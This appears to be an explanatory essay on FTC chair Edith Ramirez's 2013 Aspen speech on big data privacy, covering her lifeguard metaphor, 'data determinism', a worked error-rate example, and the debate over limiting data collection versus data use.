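# Edith Ramirez's 2013 Aspen speech on big data, "A View from the Lifeguard's Chair"

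## What did Ramirez say at Aspen, and why did she call the FTC a lifeguard?

On August 19, 2013, Edith Ramirez gave a keynote address on privacy at a technology policy conference in Aspen, Colorado. She had chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law, for five months. She spoke about "big data", which she defined, following the consultancy McKinsey, as datasets too large for ordinary database software to capture, store, manage and analyze. In *The Privacy Challenges of Big Data* (2013), subtitled "A View from the Lifeguard's Chair", Ramirez argued that the FTC could protect people's privacy without holding back innovation, and that it already knew how. The FTC marked the text "As Prepared for Delivery", so her speech on the day may have differed.

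### The speaker and the occasion

Ramirez grew up in Southern California and made her career there as a litigator. According to a Harvard Law School profile, she met Barack Obama when both worked on the Harvard Law Review, and she did Latino outreach for his 2008 campaign. She became one of the FTC's five commissioners on April 5, 2010. In February 2013 the FTC (2013) announced that she would succeed Jon Leibowitz as chair on March 4. A former aide told the law school that Ramirez had little interest in promoting herself, and she mostly kept out of public view. Thomas Lenard and Paul Rubin, scholars at the institute that hosted the Aspen conference, later called the address her "first major speech on privacy" in a paper attached to Lenard's *Big Data and Consumer Privacy in the Internet Economy* (2014).

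The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank that studies the economics of innovation and regulation, hosted the forum. In a mission statement reproduced by the online database LittleSis, the institute says government should intervene in digital markets only when markets fail and the proposed solution will demonstrably leave society better off. Its announcement, *FTC Chair Edith Ramirez to Keynote TPI Aspen Forum* (2013), promised an audience of leaders from business, government and academia and gave the year's theme as "Creative Destruction and Growth". Another of its notices, *Former Governor Mitch Daniels to Speak at TPI Aspen Forum* (2013), lists executives from Verizon, Dish Network and Time Warner Cable among the speakers. Ramirez was therefore explaining a regulator's job to people who mostly had reasons to want less regulation.

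In June 2013 Edward Snowden, who had worked for a national security contractor, leaked details of how the National Security Agency collected telephone and internet data. On June 26, in her speech *Reclaim Your Name* (2013), FTC commissioner Julie Brill told a Washington conference that Snowden had made concrete people's vague sense that firms as well as governments could amass information about them and use it in ways they had not agreed to. A commentary on the legal site Mondaq described her speech as an attempt to "retake the privacy discussion" for commercial data. Ramirez's prepared text two months later did not mention Snowden or the NSA. She discussed only what companies do, which is where the FTC's powers lie.

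### "Familiar" problems and "familiar" solutions

Ramirez began with the doubt over whether any government body can protect privacy when technology moves this fast, and she answered that it can. She said big data might transform the economy, but its privacy challenges were "familiar", though on an unprecedented scale, and so were the solutions. She illustrated this with the local aspen trees, whose leaves turn from green to bright yellow in late summer, a sight that is breathtaking even though it happens every year.

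The picture is weak as an argument because stored data piles up, whereas a tree drops its leaves and grows new ones. Ramirez herself cited McKinsey's estimate that a disk able to hold all the world's music cost under $600 in 2011, and she estimated that the price had since halved. Brill gave an estimate that people and machines had generated 90 percent of the world's data in the previous two years.

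The history of the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) supports her thesis much better. Ramirez called this 1970 statute the first "big data" privacy law, because Congress passed it out of worry that growing databases could harm people in ways they could not see. Brill had told the same story at more length. By the 1960s, credit reporting agencies held files on millions of Americans. The files let people borrow from bankers who did not know them, but they contained errors, and the agencies could draw inferences from them that had been impossible ten years earlier. Congress responded with rules on how the agencies and their customers could use the information. If that is a fair description of the 1960s, the problem of big data had arisen before, and the law had found a way to deal with it.

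Brill was less confident than Ramirez that the old answer still worked at the new scale. She said that big data "strains the seams" of the FCRA and was testing the principle of notice and choice, under which companies tell people about their data practices and people accept or refuse them. Her example was the retailer Target, which had used customers' purchases to work out who was pregnant. Brill did not think Target could have asked for meaningful consent to that. She asked her audience to imagine a sign on the store wall announcing that the company would analyze their shopping to predict their health conditions.

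Two passages in Ramirez's speech fit poorly with the word "familiar". She described "data determinism", her term for judging individuals by inferences or correlations that may be unwarranted, as a by-product of big data analytics, and distinguished it from risks that predate big data. She also called de-identification, the removal of identifying details from data, a technique "uniquely applicable" to the rise of big data. Lenard and Rubin took up the word to dispute it, titling their May 2014 paper "Big Data, Privacy and the Familiar Solutions". A month later, in *Aspen Panel* (2014), the institute announced that its next forum would discuss whether big data raised "new and different privacy issues". When Ramirez returned to Aspen in August 2016, she said in *Protecting Consumer Privacy in the Digital Age* (2016) that the overarching challenge was still "a familiar one".

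### The order of the speech

Ramirez dealt first with the FTC's role and its legal powers. She then went through five risks:

1. Companies may collect personal data indiscriminately, on the theory that more is always better.
2. Consumers may lose any meaningful choice about what companies collect.
3. Large stores of sensitive data attract thieves, and a breach does more damage as the store grows.
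4. Firms build profiles of people behind the scenes, above all data brokers, which gather consumer information from many sources and sell it.
5. Companies may fall into data determinism.

Her remedies came from the FTC's 2012 Privacy Report, a set of recommendations to businesses and lawmakers. One of them, "privacy by design," means building privacy into a product during development. A company following it would ask, before launch, whether its security suits the sensitivity of the data, whether its analysis is refined enough to draw correlations with reasonable confidence, and whether the planned uses could lose someone money, damage their reputation or lead to unfair treatment.

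"Simplified choice" means telling people who is collecting their data and why, and giving them an easy way to refuse. The 2012 report recommended offering this choice only where a practice does not fit the context of the transaction or the customer's relationship with the company. For example, a shop would need to ask before selling a customer's address, but not before using it to ship a parcel. For web browsing, Ramirez wanted a workable "Do Not Track" option.

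Ramirez relied most on the last remedy, transparency, which she prescribed for all five risks. People cannot refuse a practice they have never heard of, or contest a decision without knowing what went into it. None of the three principles was itself a legal duty, and Ramirez renewed the FTC's call for a privacy law that would draw on them.

### The lifeguard

The speech's subtitle comes from an image Ramirez used early on. She said she had grown up in a beach town and thought of the FTC as the lifeguard, whose job "is not to spoil anyone's fun" but to see that nobody gets hurt. For big data, this meant getting out of the way of innovation while making sure that companies respect privacy.

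Taken literally, the lifeguard comparison places few demands on companies in advance. Swimmers do not need permission to enter the water, and lifeguards do not tell them which stroke to use. The regulator has more to do, because it must keep watching and step in when someone is in trouble, without waiting for a drowning. A host that wants government to act only when markets fail could be comfortable with most of that.

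At the end of the speech, Ramirez added that lifeguards must also look out for approaching storms, tidal patterns and shifts in the current. This broader job description covers the FTC's research as well as its lawsuits. The agency had ordered nine data brokers to hand over information about their business, and it planned a November workshop on household devices that connect to the internet. Ramirez also changed how innovation fits the comparison, from the fun that a lifeguard should not spoil to a wave that the FTC must keep privacy from going under.

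Between these two passages, Ramirez said that companies should not collect or keep personal information without an identified purpose that needs it, a rule she called the "First Commandment of data hygiene". A company can break this rule without hurting anybody, so enforcing it would go beyond a lifeguard's role. Early readers disagreed about how seriously to take the rule. Alan Friel, in *Advertising Age*, quoted the lifeguard promise and wrote that much of the rest of the speech could be read as "mandates for industry". Inside Privacy, the blog of the law firm Covington & Burling, classed the same passages as "best practices".

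Ramirez did have a reason that brings the two closer together. Once a company has exposed someone's medical history, no enforcement action can make it private again, so rescue comes too late for this kind of injury. Real lifeguards also put up flags and close the water on bad days. But flags do spoil some fun, which her opening promise left out. The comparison is also difficult to apply to data brokers, because a lifeguard can see the swimmers, whereas Ramirez complained that consumers know nothing about the brokers, and the FTC itself had to use compulsory orders to find out how they worked. When she came back in 2016, she dropped the lifeguard and compared the task to a gymnast's on the balance beam, which at least allows for two aims that can conflict.

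### The powers she claimed, tried on one company

Ramirez named four legal tools: the separate bans on unfair and on deceptive acts or practices in commerce under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the FCRA, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). An invented company, ScoreCo, shows how differently they work. ScoreCo buys shopping records, copies social media profiles, notes which web browser each job applicant used to fill in the form, and sells employers a score that predicts how long the applicant would stay. The browser detail reflects a finding cited in the FTC's *Big Data* (2016) that applicants who had installed their own browser performed better and changed jobs less often. *Big Data* warned that an employer who screened on this could turn away qualified people.

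The FCRA fits ScoreCo best. As Brill summarized it, a firm that collects information from multiple sources and provides it for decisions on jobs, credit, insurance or housing must make the information as accurate as possible and ensure that customers use it for proper purposes. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the employer must also tell the applicant in a separate written document that it will obtain a report, get her written authorization, and give her a copy of the report and a summary of her rights before rejecting her because of it. After rejecting her, the employer must send an adverse-action notice, which Ramirez stressed, telling her that the report counted against her. In a footnote, Ramirez cited the FTC's 2012 case against Spokeo, a data broker that paid $800,000 over allegations that it had sold personal information for screening job applicants without following the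 FCRA.

Eightfold AI now faces much the same question in court. In January 2026 job applicants sued the company, whose customers include Microsoft and Chevron, alleging that it compiled "hidden" consumer reports, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). The alleged reports include a "likelihood of success" score from 0 to 5, according to the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another federal agency, said in 2024 that the FCRA covers hiring scores of this kind, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025, as Built In noted. By late April 2026 the case had moved to federal court, Akin (2026) reported. Ramirez spoke as if the FCRA's reach were settled, and for a broker like Spokeo it was. The Eightfold plaintiffs are asking a court to decide whether it also covers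 a modern scoring company.

Deception depends on what ScoreCo has promised, so a company that promises nothing is harder to sue on this ground. If ScoreCo's website says it deletes profiles after a year but it keeps them for ten, the FTC can sue, as it had sued Google, Facebook and Myspace for breaking commitments to keep data confidential. The FTC could do so even though applicants are not ScoreCo's customers. It later brought a deception case against InMobi, an advertising network that worked behind other companies' apps. Ramirez said in 2016 that InMobi had misrepresented when it tracked people's locations.

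The FTC can find a practice unfair even if the company made no promise, but it has to show three things: that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid it, and that its benefits do not outweigh the harm. If ScoreCo leaves its files unprotected and thieves take them, the FTC has a strong case, because applicants lose money, they could not have avoided a company they had never heard of, and nobody benefits from the weak security. The case is harder if the score is wrong about one applicant in ten. The lost job may well be a substantial injury, but ScoreCo would answer that employers hire better on the whole and that other applicants benefit, and the FTC would have to weigh those benefits against the harm. The law firm BakerHostetler noted that the FTC's 2016 report made "very limited application" of unfairness to uses of big data, and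 told industry to take comfort. If ScoreCo keeps ten years of shopping records, guards them well and never looks at them, it breaks the First Commandment, yet the FTC would struggle to name the injury. Under the unfairness test, the FTC is much like the lifeguard in the opening passage, who may act before harm occurs but must be able to identify the harm that is threatened.

COPPA requires a company to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. It would rarely affect ScoreCo, because few children that young apply for jobs, but it would matter if ScoreCo launched a career quiz for schoolchildren to start building profiles of them. The FTC had recently updated its COPPA rule to deal with data collection through social media and mobile apps.

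ScoreCo could also sell its scores for deciding who sees a job advertisement. Brill had raised the same possibility with the "e-scores" that companies used to choose which consumers would receive an offer and on what terms. She said one could argue that the FCRA did not yet cover such scores, because companies used them for marketing, not to decide eligibility. A person whom ScoreCo ranked low would then never see the job or apply for it, and they would get no notice because no employer had rejected them.

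## What is "data determinism", and does the warning hold up?

Ramirez called data determinism a by-product of analytics because the harm comes from analyzing the data, so better security would not prevent it. Suppose a lender keeps a customer's shopping records safe but concludes from them that she will probably stop paying her debts. The lender may now believe something false about her, even though nothing has leaked. If a thief published the records instead, strangers would learn something true that she wanted to keep private. Ramirez said that this second danger comes with any collection of personal information.

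She worried that companies would use such inferences to mark people as poor credit or insurance risks, or as unsuitable for a job or a school. She noted that people could already see and correct the data where the FCRA applied, but she did not mention school admissions in her summary of that law.

Ramirez's definition combines two complaints. She said companies might judge people by what correlations suggest about them instead of by what they have done or will do. The part about the past is an objection to the kind of evidence: people should be judged by their own conduct, not by their resemblance to others. The part about the future is an objection to inaccurate predictions. A perfect predictor would resolve only the second complaint.

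Kenneth Cukier and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger had already made the first complaint in their 2013 book *Big Data*. They called "the very idea of penalizing based on propensities" nauseating (quoted on Goodreads' *Big Data Quotes*), because justice requires that people be held to account only for what they have done. They thought that even perfect predictions would deny free will. In an essay published a few months before the speech, they described the method behind the problem, saying that big data is used to find "what, not why", and that this is often good enough (Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger 2013). In *The Dictatorship of Data*, they also warned that predicting what people have not yet done threatens their freedom.

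Ramirez did not cite them, and she took a milder view. She said that imperfect algorithms were no reason "to condemn the enterprise", and that data-driven decisions might be an important step forward. She conceded that people also make bad decisions because they lack information, use poor tools or are biased. So she accepted prediction in principle, and most of her argument is about the people for whom the predictions are wrong.

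### What an error rate of one in ten means

Ramirez said that a company might tolerate an error rate of one in ten, or one in a hundred, because it would still be right in general, but that the result might feel like "arbitrariness-by-algorithm" to a person it had misjudged. The rates were hypothetical, and she did not work through them. They matter a good deal because an overall error rate does not show who bears the errors.

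In an invented example, a lender receives 1,000,000 applications, and 2% of the applicants would default. Its model flags 90% of those who would default and wrongly flags 10% of those who would repay.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would default | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Would repay | 98,000 | 882,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 116,000 | 884,000 | 1,000,000 |

The model is wrong about 100,000 people, or one in ten. But about 84% of the people it flags (98,000 of 116,000) would have repaid. This happens because good borrowers outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so even a small share of them is a large number of people. If the model wrongly flagged only 1% of good borrowers, its overall error rate would fall to about 1.2%, close to Ramirez's one in a hundred. Even then, about 35% of the people it flagged would be good borrowers.

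The lender could be happy with the first model. If a default costs it $10,000 and a repaid loan earns it $500, rejecting everyone flagged saves $180 million and gives up $49 million. Approving everybody would be more accurate, with only 20,000 errors, a fifth as many as the model makes. But it would be less profitable, because a default costs the lender much more than turning away a borrower who would have repaid.

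Still, about 15.5% of flagged applicants would default, compared with 2% of all applicants, so the lender has a sound reason to expect more defaults from the flagged group. But the inference is false for most of the people flagged, and Ramirez's definition does not settle whether that makes it "unwarranted".

### "Big data can only improve this process"

Thomas Lenard and Paul Rubin, scholars at the institute that hosted her speech, criticized this gap in *Big Data, Privacy and the Familiar Solutions* (2014). They wrote that it was unclear which inferences Ramirez thought unwarranted, and that her criticism would apply to quantitative decisions throughout the economy. Schools rely on test scores, and the FTC itself uses class rank in hiring lawyers. These decisions also rely on correlations, often with a single number. When a decision uses more data points, any one of them is less likely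 to determine the outcome, and companies pay for the analysis because they want to get decisions right. Lenard and Rubin therefore expected big data to reduce mistakes and arbitrariness. They pointed to ZestFinance, a company that used many more variables than a traditional credit score to help lenders make small loans to people who would otherwise not qualify.

They are right that the alternative to an algorithm is usually a cruder guess, and Ramirez had said much the same about human decisions. The ZestFinance example also supports their point, because a lender that rejects everyone without a credit history is judging by category as well. But they assume that accuracy is in a company's interest. The invented lender above wanted profit, and the policy with five times as many errors was more profitable. More data would probably improve its model, but the lender would still set the threshold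 based on its own costs.

More data can also mislead, because a correlation can fail without warning if nobody knows what produced it. Google Flu predicted outbreaks from 45 search terms chosen by testing 450 million models. Lenard and Rubin called it the "poster child for big data" and blamed a glitch for its overestimate of the 2013 flu season. In its 2016 report on big data, the FTC used it as a prime example of the limits of correlation. The FTC said its estimates became highly inaccurate over time, perhaps because news stories about flu led healthy people to search for it.

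Credit scores offer some evidence of how stable such judgments are. In *The Scored Society*, law professors Citron and Pasquale (2014) cited a study of 500,000 files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three main credit bureaus. They took this as a sign that a substantial share of the assessments was arbitrary. The bureaus may hold different records on the same person, so the figure alone does not prove that, but it does show that a borrower's apparent risk could depend heavily on which bureau a lender used.

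Citron and Pasquale also noticed that a score can help cause what it predicts. A lender that considers someone risky charges her more, and the higher payments make default more likely. If she then defaults, the prediction will look correct in the lender's records, and more data of this sort would only make the model look more accurate.

### Sorting by race or sex without meaning to

Ramirez said that, at the very least, companies must ensure that their algorithms do not accidentally classify people by categories that society has decided not to use, "by law or ethics". She named race, ethnic background, gender and sexual orientation. Lenard and Rubin, who were defending accuracy, gave an example of a correlation that they thought nobody would call unwarranted: car insurers differentiate by the gender of young drivers, presumably because gender predicts accident costs. But gender is on Ramirez's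 list, and her limit applies even when a company's predictions are accurate.

The word "accidentally" makes her demand hard to meet, since a company cannot comply just by deleting a column from its data. The FTC described a study that combined Facebook "Likes" with limited survey information and correctly predicted a user's ethnic origin 95% of the time and a man's sexual orientation 88% of the time. A model with access to such data can infer the deleted information even if no one intended it. An ordinary fact, such as how far someone lives from work, can also act as a proxy for race. One employer found that people who lived near their jobs stayed longer, but another left distance out of its hiring algorithm because neighborhoods differ in their racial makeup.

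The FTC explained that a lender commits "disparate treatment" if it treats an applicant differently because of a protected trait. Even if it does not intend to discriminate, it may be liable for "disparate impact" if a neutral rule, such as one using zip codes, disproportionately harms a protected group. The law does not ban every such proxy. The lender can defend the rule by showing a legitimate business need, but it may still lose if a less discriminatory method would meet that need.

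Lenard and Rubin thought the evidence of discrimination was thin. A White House report of May 2014 had cited E-Verify, a system that employers use to check whether people may work in the United States. E-Verify at first wrongly failed to confirm 0.3% of citizens and 2.1% of noncitizens. Lenard and Rubin replied that noncitizens' cases need more information, such as a work permit. That explains the gap and may well clear the system of discrimination, but a noncitizen with a valid permit is still seven times as likely as a citizen to have to prove again that they may work.

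A company that follows Ramirez's advice to collect less data may find it harder to check for proxies, and so harder to follow her advice not to discriminate. The FTC acknowledged that a company trying to correct for past prejudice in its data might have to collect demographic information it would not otherwise want.

### Can a rejected applicant do anything with an explanation?

Ramirez asked for transparency, "meaningful oversight" and procedures to fix decisions that had wrongly categorized someone. Even a much better model would misclassify some people, who would still need a way to challenge the result. Lenard and Rubin doubted that these remedies would help. They argued that a rejected loan applicant gains little from seeing the equation, and that even an informed consumer could hardly follow how a credit score combines its inputs. A right of correction also invites people to "correct"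 true but unflattering facts, and easier access to files could help fraudsters.

The point about the equation is good, and Citron and Pasquale had already proposed something more useful. They quoted Ramirez with approval, borrowed her phrase "arbitrariness-by-algorithm" and asked how the FTC could put her aspirations into practice. They suggested, among other things, letting people test how changes to their own records would affect their scores. Suppose a woman has a bill that is thirty days overdue. She can take an expensive payday loan now, or work overtime and pay in forty days. The loan may be worth taking if waiting would lower her credit score by 100 points, but not if it would lower it by five. She can make that choice without understanding the formula. Canada's immigration service already let applicants test how learning French or earning a degree would change their eligibility.

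Citron and Pasquale wanted the FTC's technologists to inspect the data, the source code and the programmers' notes, and to test scoring systems for bias with hypothetical cases. Each system would keep an audit trail of the correlations behind a decision. If a company feared for its trade secrets, neutral experts could examine the trail in confidence. For important settings such as employment, insurance and health care, they went further than Ramirez and proposed licenses and audits.

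They took the worry about cheating seriously. If everyone learned that four credit accounts was the ideal number, people desperate for a loan would make sure they had four, and lenders could no longer learn much from the number. But they thought most signals of creditworthiness were hard to fake. They also admitted that many of their proposals needed legislation that Congress was not inclined to pass.

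Existing correction rights are narrower than Ramirez's brief mention suggests. Under the FCRA, people can dispute an item in their credit history, but the law does not require a bureau to reveal how it turns that history into a score. A 2003 amendment requires disclosure of four "key factors", but Citron and Pasquale found these of little use because factors such as "too many revolving accounts" are common even among people with high scores. These rights therefore don't let people challenge a bad inference from true facts, which is mostly what data determinism is about.

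The FTC had brought such a case in 2008, five years before the speech, when it sued CompuCredit, a credit card company that had allegedly rated customers as riskier because they used their cards for marriage counseling, therapy or tire repairs. The FTC later said it had settled an allegation that the company failed to disclose the practice. That left open whether a company may draw the same inference if it tells people. The case is also hard to reconcile with Lenard and Rubin's 2014 statement that there was no evidence that any of the feared threats had materialized.

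### The FTC's own inquiry

On September 15, 2014, the FTC held a workshop called "Big Data: A Tool for Inclusion or Exclusion?", which focused on people with low incomes and others whom markets serve poorly. The FTC received 65 public comments, including one from Lenard, and published its report on January 6, 2016. In the announcement, reproduced in Price's *U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Releases Report, Recommendations* (2016), Ramirez said the potential benefits of big data were significant but businesses must avoid "harmful exclusion or discrimination".

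The FTC concluded that big data could either help people or exclude them. It could help people without a conventional credit history get credit. LexisNexis, for example, sold a score that counted professional licenses and property ownership. Big data could also lead a company to refuse someone because of what other people had done. The FTC told companies to ask whether their data left out some populations, whether it carried hidden biases, how accurate their predictions were, and whether using them was fair. It suggested human oversight for important decisions about health, credit and employment.

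It also distinguished between predictions by how companies use them, which Ramirez's speech had not done, because the use determines how much error is tolerable. If 30% of people who buy diapers respond to an advertisement for baby formula, the error does little harm, since the other 70% can throw the advertisement away. But suppose a fraud detection tool marks people as "risky" because they do not use social media, and a phone company then demands extra documents from them. Those who lack the documents may get no contract and never learn why.

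WilmerHale's *FTC Report Examines Legal and Policy Considerations for Big Data Analytics* noted that the report proposed no new law, though the report warned that existing statutes already covered some uses of big data. It also didn't estimate how often the harms occurred. In TechFreedom's *FTC's Big Data Report Offers Little Analysis*, Berin Szoka complained that the agency had "no idea how large" the risks were and that no economist had taken part. Center for Data Innovation's *The FTC Understands How Big Data Helps Empower Consumers* (2016) likewise found that the report gave tangible examples of benefits but only speculated about harms.

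Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen supported the report but added a separate statement. She accepted that worries about inaccurate data were legitimate but argued that regulators had to weigh them against competition. If one company misjudges people, a rival with a better algorithm can win their business. She thought poorer people may have the most to gain, because many creditworthy poor people lack credit files, while nearly all creditworthy rich people have them. She said that giving "undue credence to hypothetical harms" could discourage the tools that would help poorer people.

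In the invented example, a rival that could pick out the 98,000 good borrowers would earn $49 million from them. That incentive is probably the best answer to Ramirez's worry about error, but a lender has trouble spotting these mistakes because it never finds out that someone it turned away would have repaid. And a rival can lend to the good borrowers who were turned away only if it judges people differently.

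### When every door has the same lock

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, the philosopher Creel and the law professor Hellman (2022) built their account of arbitrariness around this last condition. They argued that an "arbitrary" algorithmic decision most plausibly means one made by a method that serves the company's own goals badly. It can't mean a decision that followed no rule, since an algorithm is a set of rules. But a lender doesn't owe it to applicants to be good at making money, and a single mistake doesn't show that a method is arbitrary, because every method makes some. So on their view, the person Ramirez described, whom one company has misjudged, has usually suffered bad luck and not a moral wrong. They made exceptions for cases such as broken promises and discrimination by race or sex.

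Their judgment changes when many companies use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data. Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good borrowers. If their errors were independent, all five would reject about ten of the 980,000 good borrowers in the example. If they used the same model, all five would reject the same 98,000 people, even though each lender's error rate would be unchanged. Creel and Hellman argued that shutting someone out of so much opportunity needs a justification, and that an arbitrary rule cannot provide one. The problem can persist even if the algorithm passes standard tests of fairness between groups, because it may keep misjudging the same individuals.

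Real lenders fall somewhere between these extremes. Creel and Hellman cited a report that more than a third of the Fortune 100 used the same automated screening company, HireVue. They also described a system that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans but had learned to spot the word "PORTABLE", which the portable scanner stamped on its images. Patients scanned that way were more likely to have pneumonia. A hiring model could pick up an equally accidental feature and use it to judge every applicant at every client.

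Creel and Hellman propose adding some randomness. Often several models perform about equally well but reject different people. If each employer picks at random among the good models for each decision, an applicant whom one model always rejects will sometimes get through, and employers lose little or nothing. Random selection would not tell applicants why they had failed, so it does not replace Ramirez's remedies. Creel and Hellman do see uses for explanations, which can expose forbidden reasons, show people what to improve and let them correct false data.

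A lawsuit against the software company Workday resembles the situation they feared. Derek Mobley alleges that employers using its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that the tools discriminate by race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action, without deciding whether the tools discriminate.

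### The rules on automated decisions

Federal policy has moved away from disparate impact, the legal test closest to Ramirez's minimum demand. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. His order did not repeal the civil rights statutes, and private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue, but they can expect less help from federal agencies with unintentional discrimination.

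California has moved toward her remedies. Since October 2025, regulations from its Civil Rights Council have spelled out how the state's employment discrimination law applies to automated hiring tools. The state's privacy agency has also adopted rules for businesses that let technology replace human judgment in significant decisions, including lending, hiring and school enrollment. From January 2027, these businesses must notify people before using the technology, explain on request how it reached its result, and in many cases let people opt out or appeal to a person. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but its legislators postponed the law's start the following year.

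## Why did she want to limit the collection of data and not only its use?

California's rules on automated decisions govern what companies do with data they already hold. Ramirez also wanted companies to collect less data, and she devoted more of her prepared text to this than to data determinism.

### Data as coal and iron ore

Ramirez was arguing against people who thought that limits on collection were out of date. In her account, they held that data is to today's economy what coal and iron ore were to the Industrial Revolution, when nobody complained of having too much ore because it became steel for skyscrapers and fast trains. They also argued that the most valuable uses of data tend to emerge long after it is collected, so a company can't know in advance which records it will need, and customers can't meaningfully consent to a use nobody has thought of. They concluded that the law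 should leave collection alone and punish harmful uses.

Ramirez did not name anyone who held this view, but it had prominent backers. In February 2013, World Economic Forum's *Unlocking the Value of Personal Data* (2013), written with the Boston Consulting Group and subtitled "From Collection to Usage", favored rules on the use of data over "pre-emptively governing the data itself". Microsoft had proposed a similar shift in 2012. Less than a month after the speech, the Forum held a session in Dalian, China, described in World Economic Forum's *Rethinking Personal Data* (2013). Participants mentioned companies that predicted malaria hotspots by linking mobile phone data with disease records. Some also warned that a degree of misuse was inevitable whenever anyone assembled a data set, which is close to Ramirez's reason for limiting collection.

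The view gained support the next year. Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft's chief executive, argued in his *Foreign Affairs* essay "Privacy Pragmatism" that companies collected so much data, in so many ways, that asking for consent was "practically impossible". In May 2014 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology recommended to Barack Obama, in its report *Big Data and Privacy*, that policy focus "more on the actual uses of big data and less on its collection".

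Mundie and Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, sat on the working group behind that report. In *The Concerted Effort to Remove Data Collection Restrictions*, the security expert Schneier (2014) called the campaign a lobbying effort by American business. He guessed that companies feared limits on collection more than limits on use because they could slowly loosen the rules on use once they had the data.

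PCAST had technical reasons to doubt limits on collection. Sensors usually record more than their task needs. For example, a home alarm that responds to gestures may contain an ordinary phone camera, which also films everything else in the room. Data that looks harmless can also reveal sensitive facts once someone combines it with another data set or invents a new way to analyze it. A regulator who wanted to stop the collection of sensitive data would therefore often not know which data to prohibit.

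But PCAST recognized an easier case, which it called "over-collection". This happens when a program is designed to gather information unrelated to its stated purpose, such as a flashlight app that records where its users go. PCAST said people could in principle recognize this at the time of collection. It is also the clearest violation of Ramirez's First Commandment, her rule against collecting or keeping personal information that isn't needed for an identified purpose.

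### Why rules on use were not enough for her

Ramirez began by pointing out that big data is "assembled, bit-by-bit, from little data," such as records of a medical treatment, a purchase, a location, or a message to a friend. A woman who tells a lender her income to get a mortgage has agreed to let the lender use it to assess her application, but probably not to let anyone merge it with her shopping records, and nobody is likely to ask her. Ramirez thought companies should not collect personal information against people's wishes, even if they never did anything harmful with it.

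She also had practical objections to relying on use rules. Data can't be misused if it was never collected, and penalties come too late once someone's secrets are out. It may also be impossible to find out whom to punish. A smartphone holds contacts, photographs, emails and location data, and some of this is available to the phone carrier, the apps, the advertising networks that serve the apps, and the analytics firms that receive data from those networks. If someone's location history turns up where it shouldn't, any of them may be responsible. In 2013 the investigation could also be split between two agencies, because the Federal Communications Commission oversaw carriers and the FTC oversaw most of the others.

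Supporters of use rules had an answer to the smartphone problem. PCAST wanted systems that would record where data came from, who had accessed it and what they had done with it. Mundie proposed putting all personal data in a "wrapper" that would control how programs could use it, and having regulators audit those programs. *Data Minding*, a reply in *Foreign Affairs* (the copy consulted is unsigned), objected that people had proposed such wrappers many times in the previous decade with little success, probably because they would be hard to make work. A wrapper would also have to stop people who had no intention of following its rules.

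Those people are central to the best defense of Ramirez's position. In 2013 Brookman and Hans, in *Why Collection Matters*, listed five risks that arise once a company holds personal data:

- Hackers may steal it.
- An employee may snoop, as a Google engineer did when he spied on teenagers' accounts.
- The company may put it to a new use that its customers dislike.
- A government may demand it.
- People may become afraid to speak or experiment because they feel watched.

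Of these threats, a company that sincerely follows a use rule can fully prevent only unwanted new uses of the data. Even that protection can lapse if the company changes its mind, changes owners or goes bankrupt. The privacy advocates Brookman and Hans thought government access, which Ramirez had not discussed, was arguably the greatest threat. A company cannot use its privacy policy to refuse a valid order, but it cannot hand over records it does not have. Brookman and Hans said that people have a legitimate interest in limiting collection, but did not claim that this interest always outweighs a company's reasons for collecting.

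### Can the law forbid a use that nobody has imagined?

Alvaro Bedoya and David Vladeck, then at Georgetown University's law school, quoted Ramirez's speech in August 2014 when they urged the Commerce Department to reject PCAST's approach. They used PCAST's main argument against it, reasoning that if nobody can foresee how companies will use data, lawmakers cannot list the uses to forbid (Bedoya and Vladeck, 2014).

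They added that society often recognizes a harmful use only much later. In 1942 Congress repealed the confidentiality rules for the census, and the Census Bureau sent the War Department block-by-block data on where Japanese Americans lived. The government then forced many of them into internment camps. The bureau's role became public only in 2000.

The confidentiality rules restricted the use of census data, and they failed because Congress could repeal them when it wanted the data. Schneier has the same worry about companies. But the First Commandment would not have protected anyone either, because a census has an identified purpose. People would have been safer only if they could have withheld the information, which is why Bedoya and Vladeck put individual control ahead of any judgment about what the collector needs.

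They also denied that mass collection was inevitable. A shop that wants to follow customers through their phones' Wi-Fi signals has to buy equipment, and Apple had just announced that its next operating system would block the technique. Facebook had enrolled hundreds of millions of people in a facial recognition database without asking, but regulators in Ireland and Hamburg made it delete the European entries. These examples are good evidence that companies choose to collect data, but they are a weaker answer to PCAST's point about sensors, since a camera will film passersby whatever its owner intends.

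Ramirez and her defenders wanted to keep use rules. Ramirez said that some uses were "clearly out-of-bounds" and gave the FCRA and the limits on genetic information as examples. Bedoya and Vladeck thought a ban on medical profiling could have stopped Target from working out which customers were pregnant. Ramirez's limit on collection, the First Commandment, could not have done so, because a shop has to know what it is selling. The disagreement was about whether use rules could replace limits on collection.

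### What would a collection limit have cost?

Lenard and Rubin called the First Commandment "particularly ill-suited to the world of big data". Their strongest example was the arthritis drug Vioxx. The Food and Drug Administration used a database of 1.4 million patients of the health care company Kaiser Permanente to show that the drug increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. They also pointed out that the government used tax returns to decide who qualified for health insurance subsidies, a use nobody had in mind when the taxpayers filed them. Ramirez herself had praised big data for improving health care and predicting electricity demand, and they noted that these benefits often depend on reusing medical and billing records.

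But the Vioxx study would probably not have broken her First Commandment, which does not limit a company to one use of the data it needs. Kaiser needed its patients' records to treat them, which is an identified purpose, and doctors have good reason to keep a medical history for years. The tax office also needed the returns.

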